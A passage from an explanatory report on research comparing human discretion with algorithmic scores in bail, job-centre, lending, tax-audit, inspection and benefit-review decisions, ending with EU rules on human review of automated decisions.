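The trial has other limits. The analysis of mistakes used only the first year's cases, which included 109 arrests for new violent offences, too few to detect a small change. The same officials also handled cases with and without scores, so they might have learned to guess a missing score, as the Colombian credit committees seem to have done. To reduce this risk, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked only at each defendant's first case. In January 2020, four years before the final report, the county began printing the score for all eligible defendants in custody (Clark-Bernhardt,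 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

### Need and benefit in Swedish job centres

Job centres have a harder choice than bail courts, because the people with the worst prospects are not always the people whom a programme would help most. An invented example with one training place shows the difference:

| Jobseeker | Chance of finding work alone | Chance with training | Gain |
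|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 23% | 3 points |
| Björn | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Carin | 80% | 81% | 1 point |

A job centre that goes by need would choose Anna, and one that goes by benefit would choose Björn. An algorithm that predicts only the first column will recommend Anna, however accurate it is. A caseworker who overrides it and chooses Björn may seem to have misjudged Anna's prospects when he was pursuing a different aim.

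In the working paper *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) tested both aims with 2022 records from Sweden's employment service. The service's algorithm predicts each person's chance of finding work and recommends a programme for those at the highest risk of long-term unemployment. Everyone else searches alone. Jobseekers book an online meeting without knowing which caseworker they will get, so Rambjer could use the same method as the bail study.

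The test of need measured employment among people whom caseworkers left to search alone. If caseworkers had given the programme places to those with the worst prospects, the others should have found work fairly often. The employment rate among those left to search alone was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the algorithm had assigned the same number of places, and only one caseworker in five did better than the algorithm.

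Caseworkers might have been poor at predicting who would find work, or they might have had other aims. Swedish caseworkers must record a reason when they depart from a recommended programme. When they cited good job prospects as the reason for letting people search alone, those people found work more often than a random selection would have. Rambjer concludes that other aims probably account for many of the overrides. But doing better than random selection is a low standard, so poor prediction may still explain part of the shortfall.

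If caseworkers had been choosing people who would benefit from the programmes, overall employment should have risen. Instead, people who met a caseworker with a higher override rate were less likely to be in work later. But caseworkers who paid less attention to need had higher employment rates among the people they sent on programmes. That might mean they picked people who would benefit, or only that they picked people who would have found work anyway.

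Some overrides also made access to programmes more even between immigrants and natives. The algorithm recommended programmes for immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers corrected this by sending more natives. Employment then fell among natives and stayed the same among immigrants, which suggests that the natives who gained access were worse off for it.

### More help for people with good prospects

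A job-centre experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg gave caseworkers a prediction but no recommendation that they could follow or override. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) covers 3,183 people who registered between October 2013 and February 2014 and their 86 caseworkers. After the first meeting, the caseworker recorded impressions of the jobseeker and guessed how long they would be unemployed. The algorithm then made a prediction, which the caseworker saw for a random half of clients. The canton hoped that caseworkers would use it to give earlier help to people at risk of long-term unemployment.

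The caseworkers did respond to the predictions, but by giving more help to people predicted to have short spells of unemployment. They were more likely to see these clients again within a month, and the clients left unemployment faster, with no change in their later wages. The effect was strongest when the caseworker had also expected a short spell.

Arni and Körtner think the reason was blame. The software made blame harder for caseworkers to avoid, whereas Kentucky's recommendation may have protected judges from some of it. Supervisors in Swiss job centres monitor how quickly people find work, and a caseworker can usually explain a slow case by saying it was difficult. That explanation is less convincing if the software predicted 90 days and the client is still unemployed after 150, so the caseworker has a reason to keep the easy cases on schedule.

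When caseworkers did not see the prediction, they made no extra effort for people they expected to find work quickly. This is good evidence that the prediction changed their priorities, and that they do not simply prefer easy clients because such clients improve the office's figures. The evidence that blame was the reason is less direct, since the experiment randomised what caseworkers saw and did not test how supervisors would react to a missed prediction.

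### Decisions with more than one aim

Tests of overrides usually score officials against one measurable goal, but officials may reasonably care about others. Suppose a judge releases a high-risk mother because nobody else can look after her children. If she then misses court, the bail study counts the release against the judge, even if the judge foresaw this. Virginia's judges made a similar choice when they showed mercy to young offenders with high risk scores.

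Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in the city they studied allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and that judges are explicitly told this. A judge who pursues another aim therefore falls short of the legal mandate, though the researchers accept that the reason may not be poor prediction. They would be more hesitant to apply the same test to sentencing, where judges may lawfully weigh several aims.

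The researchers also checked whether judges' other aims could explain the results. Weaker judges might have focused on preventing the worst offences, but when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its harm to society, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Weaker judges also did not seem to be trading accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm, and these tended to be the more accurate ones. When defendants were grouped by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. These checks make it unlikely that a general preference for one of those groups explains the findings, but they could not detect mercy towards a mother whose children were not mentioned in the records.

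In Dane County, whether the judge's lenient overrides were improvements depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake is. Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations might be too severe unless the county regarded missed court dates and new crimes as serious enough. Judging the overrides therefore requires deciding how many people should face needless cash bail to prevent one new crime.

College admissions officers have no single goal, since they choose a whole class and weigh academic promise against applicants' circumstances and the university's needs. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) therefore asked only whether an applicant's chances depended on which score the officer saw. Because it would have been unfair to show some applicants' scores as lower than they really were, the researchers trained two models on slightly different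 past records. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave more than 70 per cent of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. Officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random for each of 19,545 applications to a selective American university in 2021–22.

A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models strongly disagreed. The officers therefore protected applicants from an arbitrary difference between the models. They may have weighed the score against essays and references, or paid it little attention. We cannot tell which from the experiment, because every officer saw a score from one model or the other. The university also wanted officers to use the scores to decide which applications to read first, which need not affect who gets a place.

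## Lenders test how much say loan officers should have, 2018–2026

A lender has a simpler aim than a college or a court. It wants borrowers to repay with interest, and its accounts eventually show whether they did. It can also send similar applications to a person, a program or both, and compare the results. Several lenders let researchers study these arrangements after 2018, but the findings seem to conflict. Car loans handled by software earned more than those handled by people, while business suppliers had fewer late payments once they could adjust the software's advice.

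### Car loans with and without an underwriter

An underwriter decides whether to grant a loan and on what terms. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied an experiment with a sample of 140,000 car loan applications, each randomly assigned to a human underwriter or an algorithm for a decision. The experiment therefore tested replacing underwriters rather than advising them.

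The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit than the human underwriters' loans and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate. If 100 of every 1,000 loans from human underwriters had defaulted, about 93 of the algorithm's would have. The algorithm's loans also carried higher interest rates, which probably accounts for some of the extra profit. But higher rates make loans harder to repay, so the lower default rate suggests that the algorithm was better at judging risk.

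The underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results got much worse while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. This may be partly because the underwriters priced loans from guidelines that simplified how to value facts such as income and credit score (Jansen and colleagues reproduce some of these guidelines). Such guidelines can work well for ordinary borrowers but badly for someone with an unusual combination of facts.

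The gap was also larger at thresholds where the underwriters' interests could differ from the lender's. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that underwriters had an incentive to price car loans too low to win the business. Indarte (2021), discussing the study at a conference, said that people did worst where they had most to gain from manipulation. The European loan officers who re-entered applicants' debts until the computer approved the loans had faced a similar temptation.

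The algorithm's advantage may depend on normal economic conditions. Khoei found that during the pandemic, default rates on car loans underwritten by algorithm rose substantially relative to those on loans underwritten by people. The change was greatest among riskier borrowers, who were more likely to lose work or income, although Jansen and colleagues found the algorithm strongest with this kind of borrower. An algorithm trained on earlier loans had no examples of a shock like the pandemic.

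### A slider for suppliers

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested whether people could improve a machine's advice instead of competing with it. The 428 lenders they studied were suppliers, not banks, and let their business customers pay later. The suppliers bought credit information from Credit2B, whose machine-learning model scored each customer from 0 to 100 for the chance of paying on time and recommended a credit limit.

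Suppliers' staff could already depart from the recommendation to some extent, but their employers often made this difficult. Most had to include the Credit2B report in the loan paperwork. Some had to follow its limit strictly, while others needed a senior manager's approval to exceed it.

On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers received a slider. It started at the machine's limit, and staff could move it towards "Conservative" or "Aggressive" if they had private information about the customer. Moving it changed the limit in the report itself, so the paperwork supported the supplier's own figure. Poland's job-centre software, by contrast, required staff to type a justification for every change.

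Credit2B's system did not record the slider movements, so the researchers inferred them from the gap between what suppliers lent and what the machine recommended. Before the experiment, this gap averaged about 51 per cent of the recommended limit in both groups. It then grew by about 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider. Their total lending did not detectably change. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and moved credit from the safest customers towards those with lower scores.

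The share of lending that became overdue fell by about 13 percentage points more in the slider group than in the other, even though the slider group lent more to customers with lower scores. This measure counts bills up to 30 days late, many of which customers may still pay. But suppliers with the slider also sent fewer debts to collection agencies, and their customers' credit scores from another company improved.

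The gains came mainly from private companies with no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. The slider made no clear difference to late payment for listed companies or for private ones with a social media account. The machine may already have had enough public information about those customers, while suppliers had information about the others that it lacked. Suppliers had written comments about 18 per cent of the customers whose lending departed most from the recommendation, compared with 6 per cent of the rest. One comment in the company's files reads "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer."

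The slider seemed to increase late payments among customers who bought from many suppliers, though the evidence for this is weak. Suppliers may have offered these customers generous credit to win their business. Orders rose much more at suppliers with the slider, but the researchers had only each supplier's total, so they could not tell which customers had placed the extra orders. If the late payers had placed them, the risk may have been worthwhile. A model that predicts only late payment cannot account for the value of extra orders.

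The experiment followed payments for only two months after the first month of slider use, so the effect might have faded later, as Kentucky judges' response to their new law did. The researchers also did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board, which is another reason to repeat the experiment elsewhere.

### A Chinese lender brings officers back

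At a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province, loan officers made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Then a legal cap on interest rates made it harder for the system to charge risky borrowers more. The system rejected so many applicants that the company could not grow as it wanted, so the company hired new loan officers and let them make the final decisions.

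The AI system now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve the loan, how much to lend, at what interest rate and for how long. An officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application before deciding. Chen and colleagues examined about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024. The loans were not randomly assigned to different ways of deciding.

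Officers were more generous than the system recommended. On average they lent about 162,000 yuan at 14.5 per cent interest, while the system had recommended 127,000 yuan at 18.2 per cent. The system had also recommended refusing 61 per cent of the loans they approved.

The officers' loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan each. Chen and colleagues estimate that the same loans would have earned 13,377 yuan on the AI system's terms. The officers did better on 52 per cent of loans, but their worst decisions lost far more than their best ones gained. The researchers then looked for circumstances in which officers did better or worse:

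| Circumstance | Change in the officer's profit relative to the AI system's, as a share of the amount lent |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that the family would support the borrower | +0.9 percentage points |
| Officer explained a lawsuit involving the borrower | +0.6 |
| Officer wrote long comments | +0.5 |
| Borrower also had loans elsewhere | −1.4 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.1 |
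| Officer was behind colleagues in the number of approvals | −0.7 |
| Officer had little experience of the borrower's industry | −0.7 |
| Officer approved the loan in the last working hour on Friday | −0.6 |
| Officer approved the loan at one of the busiest hours | −0.2 |

The first three rows concern soft information. A pending lawsuit normally suggests risk, for example, but one officer noted that the client was the plaintiff. In another case, the borrower's son was willing to help pay the interest.

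Several of the negative rows seem to reflect officers' incentives. An officer's bonus depended partly on the number of loans approved, and a large screen in the meeting room showed everybody's progress. On 1 July 2024 the company began to weight the number of loans equally with the default rate of those approved in the previous 12 months. After that, hometown ties and Friday afternoons no longer had a clear effect on profit, and soft information was worth more. Falling behind colleagues still reduced profit. Complex applications and busy hours reduced it more than before, perhaps because officers now had to think harder about each case.

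In these comparisons, the researchers estimated the AI system's profit by assuming that borrowers would have accepted its higher interest rates and repaid the same proportion of the loan. They also credited the system with profit on loans it would have refused. The estimate therefore compares two sets of terms for the same borrowers, and does not show whether the company was right to bring its officers back. The data also leave out applicants the officers rejected, some of whom might have been profitable.

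Officers' larger loans could also make some of their judgements look worse than they were. Suppose an officer lends 160,000 yuan where the system recommended 120,000, and the borrower defaults on half. The officer's loan loses 80,000 yuan, while the recommended loan would have lost 60,000. Officers will therefore tend to look worse with any group that defaults often, even if they judged that group as carefully as the rest. Borrowers with loans elsewhere may be such a group. Loan size explains the Friday result less easily, because riskier borrowers have no obvious reason to arrive at the end of the week.

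### Showing officers the algorithm's reasons

A lender can also try to make officers' disagreements more useful without changing their pay or authority. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on this with people who evaluate loan applications. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the researchers varied whether evaluators could see the main signals behind the algorithm's recommendation. All the evaluators could depart from the recommendation.

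In an invented example, an algorithm recommends rejecting a shopkeeper and lists her steady income and punctual repayments among its main reasons. Those facts would normally count in her favour, so an evaluator who sees them has grounds to question the recommendation, while one who sees only "reject" may not notice anything odd. Lu calls this kind of mismatch "self-contradiction" and says overrides were most useful when evaluators noticed one.

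Evaluators who saw the signals did not override the algorithm substantially more often, but their overrides were more likely to correct its mistakes. The algorithm was already accurate, and overriding it too often made decisions worse. The gains came from a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected it. In Douglas County, by contrast, caseworkers who disagreed with a score often attributed the disagreement to facts that the model had not used.

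According to Lu, the evaluators rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. He considers this fairer because a wrongful rejection harms the applicant. But this result does not show that the evaluators treated different groups of applicants more equally. In the interview, Lu also gives no effect sizes and does not explain how the researchers learned whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

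A separate experiment at a large Asian microloan company provides some evidence about one such difference. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, varied the amount of information and the explanations that evaluators received. Evaluators did best with both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. Lu and Zhang report that this combination increased accuracy and reduced gender bias, which they attribute to evaluators rethinking the case. More information alone might not have been enough, since the Chinese loan officers Liu studied had used only a fraction of what was in their files.

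### A banker's name on the advice

A bank might keep a person involved in a decision even if that person does not improve it. One reason is legal, because the EU's highest court has ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. Another is that customers may be more willing to accept advice from a person. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested this second reason at a large German savings bank. The experiment covered advice to customers who might invest in other people's loans, not decisions about who could borrow.

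The researchers trained a model on past loans. Then 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, saw the model's risk estimates and gave their final recommendations. In 70 per cent of cases, they agreed with the model on whether to invest. Their final advice was no more accurate than the model's, and any loss of accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

Next, the researchers asked customers in two branches to decide whether to invest in ten loans, with €100 to invest in each. Customers decided once without advice and again after receiving it. At random, the researchers told them that the advice came from one of three sources:

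- an AI system
- a banker working with an AI system
- a banker, with no mention of AI

The last two groups received the same advice. Customers made the final decisions about their investments, and some later received the real returns from one of those decisions.

The analysis covered 130 customers. Their final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker working with AI than when it came from AI alone. The two sources gave different advice on some loans, but on the four where their advice was identical, customers still followed it more often with a banker involved (79 per cent of the time) than without (68 per cent).

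Customers followed the advice about as often when the researchers did not mention the AI, so they were probably responding to the banker's presence rather than to the idea that a banker and an AI make a good team. The effect was clear for riskier loans but not for safer ones. In a later online experiment with 100 participants, Yang and colleagues found signs that a banker's involvement made people more comfortable relying on the advice, but no sign that people relied on it because they thought it was more accurate.

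Following the advice was profitable in this case because seven of the ten recommendations were right. Customers who heard that a banker had worked with the AI earned an estimated 45 per cent more on their final decisions than customers who heard only about the AI. The same trust could have lost them money if the advice had been bad. The researchers told customers that one banker had produced the advice, but for each loan they used the most common answer among the bankers who had assessed it. A bank could therefore increase customers' confidence by naming a banker who had added little to the decision.

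### Why the results conflict

The car-loan and supplier experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things. Jansen and colleagues compared people deciding alone with a machine deciding alone. Costello and colleagues compared suppliers who could easily adjust a machine's recommendation with suppliers who had less freedom to adjust it. A machine could make better decisions than people working without it, and people's corrections could still improve those decisions.

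What the officers knew probably explains much of the remaining difference. Suppliers took orders from their customers and heard gossip about them, and the suppliers' adjustments helped most where public information was scarce. The car-loan underwriters mainly had to price risks that the lender had already recorded, which a computer can do more consistently. The Chinese officers were in between. In a half-hour meeting they could learn that a son would help his father, but they could not become experts in an unfamiliar industry.

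Private information is less valuable if the officer gains from ignoring it. Underwriters who want to win a loan may price it too low whatever they know about the borrower. The change in bonuses at the Chinese lender is the most direct evidence on pay, but every officer moved to the new scheme on the same day, so something else that changed in the second half of 2024 may have contributed. Chen and colleagues also left out unfinished loans, and loans made late in the year had less time to finish, so the two halves of the year may contain different kinds of loan.

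The way loan officers are asked for their opinion may matter too. Costello and colleagues gave every supplier with a slider the same instruction to use private information, so they could not separate the instruction's effect from that of the extra freedom. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that such prompts help, because they varied whether evaluators saw the algorithm's signals, which gave them something specific to check. No experiment varied information, pay and prompts together, so it is difficult to say how much each contributes.

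These studies may also make both software and staff look better than they are. Lenders have little reason to let researchers publish evidence that an algorithm is losing money or that officers favour friends, and journals tend to prefer clear effects to inconclusive ones. The companies that took part may also be unusual. Khoei notes that car lenders differ widely in how much they automate. Those that still employ many underwriters may have borrowers who are hard to judge from records. Their staff would then add more than the same people could elsewhere.

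## Choosing whom to audit, inspect or review, 2016–2026

A tax office can audit only some of the firms that file returns, and a city's inspectors cannot visit every restaurant each month, whereas a lender has to decide on every application it receives. The choice of which cases to examine determines much of what happens to people, whoever makes the later decision. Even so, agencies that use software to make this choice often say that it only selects cases and that staff still make the decisions.

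### What selection decides

Being selected affects even people who have done nothing wrong. A full tax audit in Senegal can put inspectors in a firm's offices for several weeks, and some Dutch parents waited months for their childcare allowance while staff reviewed their applications. Selection also affects people who are not selected, because nobody finds the mistakes in their cases.

In an invented example, a benefit office pays 1,000 households in each of two districts, North and South, and overpays 50 households in each. Its staff can review 400 files. A model picks 300 from North and 100 from South, and within each district it does no better than chance. The reviewers never make a mistake.

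| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Households overpaid | 50 | 50 |
| Files reviewed | 300 | 100 |
| Overpayments found | 15 | 5 |
| Overpayments missed | 35 | 45 |
| Correctly paid households reviewed | 285 | 95 |

A person made every decision on these files, and every decision was right. Reviewers found an overpayment in 5 per cent of the files from each district, so an audit of their work would show equal treatment. Yet a correctly paid household in North was three times as likely to be reviewed as one in South, and an overpaid household in South was more likely to keep the money. The office's records show 15 overpayments in North and 5 in South. If managers use those totals to decide where to review next year, they will send even more reviewers to North.

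The number of reviews an agency carries out also affects how evenly they fall across groups. Suppose a model ranks 1,000 people, half from group A and half from group B. The top 500 include 300 people from A and 200 from B, and the top 100 include 80 from A and 20 from B. With 500 reviews, the agency checks 60 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B. With 100 reviews, it checks 16 per cent of A and 4 per cent of B. The smaller number of reviews narrows the gap from 20 percentage points to 12, but people in A go from being one and a half times as likely as people in B to face a review to being four times as likely.

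*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows mathematically that under strict ranking this ratio can grow without limit as places become scarcer. If an agency instead reserves a fixed share of places for each category of people, a smaller budget reduces everyone's chances in proportion, provided no category has more places than people. The paper is theoretical and mainly concerns things people want, such as housing, but the same arithmetic applies to unwanted things such as audits.

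### Boston's restaurant inspectors

Boston's health inspectors largely decide for themselves which restaurants in their part of the city to visit next. The city wants them to visit the riskiest first but also encourages them to group nearby visits. *Crowdsourcing City Government* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues) describes how an open tournament gave the city low-cost algorithms for predicting hygiene violations. The city chose the runner-up because it would be easier to run in-house than the winner.

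*How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this algorithm in February and March 2016. At the start of each of four periods, inspectors ranked the restaurants in their area by how soon they thought each should be inspected. Two algorithms ranked the same restaurants. The simple one used only the average number of violations at past inspections. The other, a machine-learning model, also used data from the review site Yelp, such as ratings, prices and opening hours. Each inspector then received a single list that mixed the top 15 restaurants from all three rankings in random order.

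The researchers gave a weight of 1 to minor violations such as building defects, 2 to critical violations such as fruit flies, and 5 to violations that could directly cause illness, such as poor refrigeration.

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Average weighted violations found | Share of these restaurants inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector | 8.2 | 61% |
| Simple algorithm | 12.2 | 32% |
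| Machine-learning algorithm | 12.7 | 31% |

Both algorithms led inspectors to about 50 per cent more weighted violations than the inspectors' own choices did. The small difference between the two algorithms could easily be chance, so the city could have achieved most of the gain with a spreadsheet calculation.

Inspectors could not visit every restaurant on their lists, and they favoured the ones they had picked themselves. By a rough calculation, an inspector with time for 14 visits can expect to find about 115 weighted violations if she uses only her own ranking, and about 178 if she uses only the machine-learning one. If she makes nine visits from her own ranking and five from the algorithm's, she can expect about 137. That is only about a third of the improvement she would get by using the algorithm's ranking for every visit.

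This calculation assumes that the restaurants an inspector skipped were as dirty as the ones she visited. The researchers checked whether inspectors had mostly visited the restaurants the algorithms ranked highest, and found only small differences. But inspectors may have used their own knowledge to choose among the algorithms' suggestions. If they visited the places they too suspected, the skipped ones were probably cleaner, and the calculation overstates the algorithms' advantage.

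Some of the departures may have served other aims. Compared with the inspectors, the algorithms ranked fewer chain restaurants and more restaurants with what the researchers call ethnic cuisine near the top, and some inspection departments are wary of targeting these restaurants. An inspector who spread her visits more evenly for this reason would look disobedient in the data. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, concludes that inspectors overrode the algorithms partly to serve other goals, but without improving outcomes. The researchers also interviewed 55 inspection departments. Some had tried using data to set priorities, and all of them left inspectors considerable authority.

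### Tax audits in Senegal

Boston's result suggests that inspectors should follow the ranking more closely. A larger experiment in Senegal suggests the opposite, because inspectors there were better at choosing whom to inspect.

Until 2018, Senegal's tax inspectors chose all their audits themselves, using rules of thumb such as avoiding firms with low turnover or a recent audit. The tax administration then used a risk score to choose about half of the audits (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022, *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?*). The score compared what a firm declared with what others reported about it. For example, a firm that declares sales of 200 million CFA francs looks suspicious if government departments alone paid it 300 million. The score also took into account whether a firm's figures were unusual for its kind of business. The researchers used a formula inspectors could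 understand, and had too few past audit results to rely on machine learning.

Each tax unit chose half of its full audits, in which a team visits the firm, and the rest were selected by score. For audits that an inspector does alone from the office, inspectors chose 45 per cent, another 45 per cent were selected by score, and the remaining 10 per cent were selected at random.

Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) report in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* that audits chosen by inspectors did better on almost every measure than audits chosen by an algorithm. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out an audit the algorithm had selected. The algorithm's audits detected 47 per cent less evasion and were less cost-effective.

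The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In 2022 the researchers found that both methods uncovered similar evasion relative to a firm's turnover. An earlier abstract of Bachas and colleagues' later paper gave a shortfall of 89 per cent instead of 47. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the code for a World Bank review of the paper and reproduced every result in the main text. This makes a calculation error less likely, but does not settle which analysis is best.

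The size of the firms may explain much of the difference. In the 2022 analysis, the firms that inspectors chose had on average 50 to 80 per cent more revenue than those the algorithm chose. If they were 65 per cent larger and both groups hid the same share of their revenue, auditing one of the algorithm's firms would uncover about 39 per cent less money, even if the algorithm were just as good at spotting dishonest firms. The algorithm ranked firms within groups of comparable firms, which is a sensible way to spread audits across the economy but not to raise the most revenue per audit.

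Inspectors also knew things that the data did not include. Only about 28 per cent of taxpayers appeared in records from customs, government purchasers or trading partners. According to the 2022 analysis, audits selected by the score were more likely than those selected by inspectors to uncover evasion among firms with such records, and less likely among other firms. The 2025 paper estimates that even a machine-learning algorithm would have increased detected evasion only moderately, so the formula's simplicity was not the main problem.

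The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of poor case selection from that of low effort by inspectors. The same inspectors carried out both kinds of audit and could put less work into cases they had not chosen, and the law did not allow them to be paid to treat both kinds alike. For some office audits, the researchers gave inspectors a summary of the firm's main risks and detailed data about it. This made inspectors more likely to start the audits but did not significantly increase what they found. Inspectors' reluctance to start the algorithm's cases was stronger for full audits. IGC, a research centre that studies economic growth in developing countries, regards implementation as the main bottleneck. It also notes that firms rated the algorithm's audits less favourably.

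Letting a computer choose which firms to audit did not reduce corruption either, possibly because inspectors who could no longer spare a firm from an audit could still strike a deal with it during the audit.

Senegalese officials did not have the same advantage when valuing property for tax. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) found that algorithms in Dakar were more accurate and fairer than officials using their discretion. The researchers attribute the gap to officials' limited knowledge, not to collusion with owners. A tax inspector may know the larger firms in her district well, but few officials can know what thousands of houses are worth. After accounting for the size of the tax bill, the researchers also found that property owners were indifferent to whether an algorithm had made the decision.

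Even accurate selection may not lead to a penalty. IGC describes an Indian state where machine learning could reliably identify ghost firms. Inspections based on it did not necessarily lead to more enforcement, because the models' predictions only partly matched what officials could legally act on.

### Who gets which case in Peru

Software can also assign cases to staff. Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, had a large backlog of cases against firms in 2023 and hired dozens of temporary legal analysts to reduce it. Each case requires a statement of charges, an assessment and a final decision. A case expires if the agency doesn't finish it within nine months of notifying the firm of the charges, or twelve with an extension. Managers had always assigned the cases themselves, and often gave some analysts far more work than others.

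The agency commissioned an algorithm that estimated how many days each case would take and filled the analysts' lists so that they would finish as many cases as possible in the time available. The agency ran it in June 2023, before hiring 34 of the 104 analysts who were to receive a list, so the algorithm could not account for who would work on those 34 lists.

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested the system in a randomised trial with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. The algorithm first made a list of cases for every analyst. The agency then erased the control group's lists, and managers assigned those cases as they saw fit. Separately, only some cases displayed suggested completion dates.

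Analysts finished about 40 per cent of cases by the end of the year. Automated assignment lowered this share by 5 percentage points, while suggested dates raised it by about 4 points. The evidence for both effects is fairly weak, because they were significant only at the 10 per cent level, and only after the researchers adjusted for differences between analysts and cases. The dates helped mainly with cases that managers assigned. Neither change had a detectable effect on fines or on how often firms appealed and won.

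Ferreira and Cermeño León think automated assignment did worse because managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts. In an invented example, a complex case takes an experienced analyst 20 days and a new one 50, while a simple case takes them 10 and 15. With 40 days available, a manager who gives the complex case to the experienced analyst gets both cases finished. If the algorithm gives it to the new analyst instead, it will be late, even though each analyst has one case and the workload looks fair.

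This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not find that the harm was significantly greater for complex cases or inexperienced analysts. The managers may also have done better in the trial than they normally would, because they had fewer analysts than usual to assign and could give each one more thought. The trial did not test a compromise in which managers could change the algorithm's lists.

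### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

In 2023, Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a model for choosing which benefit applications to investigate. The city hoped the model would choose better and more fairly than caseworkers, and wanted to make sure it was fair before it affected anyone's application. Lighthouse Reports, which examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reported that the city left nationality and gender out of the model. An early version still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers reduced this gap by giving some past cases more weight when they trained the model.

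The correction did not work on new applicants. In the live pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did, without being better at picking the ones that needed investigation. The city abandoned it. A model that is balanced on past investigations will stay balanced only if new applicants resemble the people staff previously chose to investigate. The comparison with caseworkers was just as important, because even a perfectly balanced model would have had little value if it sent more people to investigators without finding more problems.

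### Universal Credit reviews in Britain

When DWP checked the fairness of its model for benefit advances, it found equivalent refusal rates for the UK and non-UK nationals whom the model referred. The invented districts of North and South also had equal rates of this kind, although one faced three times as many reviews for no good reason. The refusal rates therefore cannot show whether the model's extra referrals of non-UK nationals were justified. The department's randomly chosen control group, if large enough, could help by showing how often staff refuse people of each nationality when the model plays no part in choosing them.

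In 2026 DWP disclosed that it was also testing a machine-learning model to help choose claims for Targeted Case Review, a programme that looks for incorrect Universal Credit payments. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department said its staff would always decide each selected case. Its top civil servant, Sarah Healey, said the trial would follow existing equality standards and the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly. DWP keeps some of the model's criteria secret to protect the benefit system from abuse.

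The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that criticises the plan, said that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. It also reported that only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error. DWP responded to such concerns that the reviews had already saved £1.7 billion, but that figure covers the whole programme and does not measure how well the new model selects cases.

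A better model could reduce needless reviews, but how much depends on how managers use it. At a success rate of 21 per cent, 1,000 reviews find 210 errors and involve 790 people who were paid correctly. If a model raised the rate to 30 per cent, DWP could find the same 210 errors with 700 reviews, and so review 300 fewer people. It could also keep doing 1,000 reviews and find 300 errors, but 700 correctly paid people would still have to prove that they had done nothing wrong.

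## Legal duties of human review, and whether the review is real, 2018–2026

DWP responds to concerns about its case-selection model by promising that staff will decide every case. Organisations have a legal as well as a political reason to promise this, because the best-known European rule on automated decisions applies only when no person takes part. Lawmakers have since added other duties to have people review decisions, but these protect people only if the reviewer can and does change decisions.

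### Article 22 and the token reviewer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person normally has the right to ask for a human to intervene, to give their own view and to contest the result.

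The word "solely" in Article 22 has long worried lawyers, according to *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a summary by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters. If a bank's computer refuses 400 loan applications a day and the refusals go straight to the applicants, Article 22 applies. If an employee first spends a second clicking "confirm" on each refusal, the bank could argue that a person took part, and so avoid Article 22 with less than seven minutes' work a day.

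European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture", and the British regulator later wrote that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22. Both statements were guidance, and neither defined precisely how much review was enough.

### When the score is the decision

In 2018 a German woman, known in court papers as OQ, complained about the credit bureau Schufa. A lender had refused her a loan after Schufa sent it negative information about her. She asked Schufa what data it held about her and wanted it to delete entries she believed were wrong. Schufa gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

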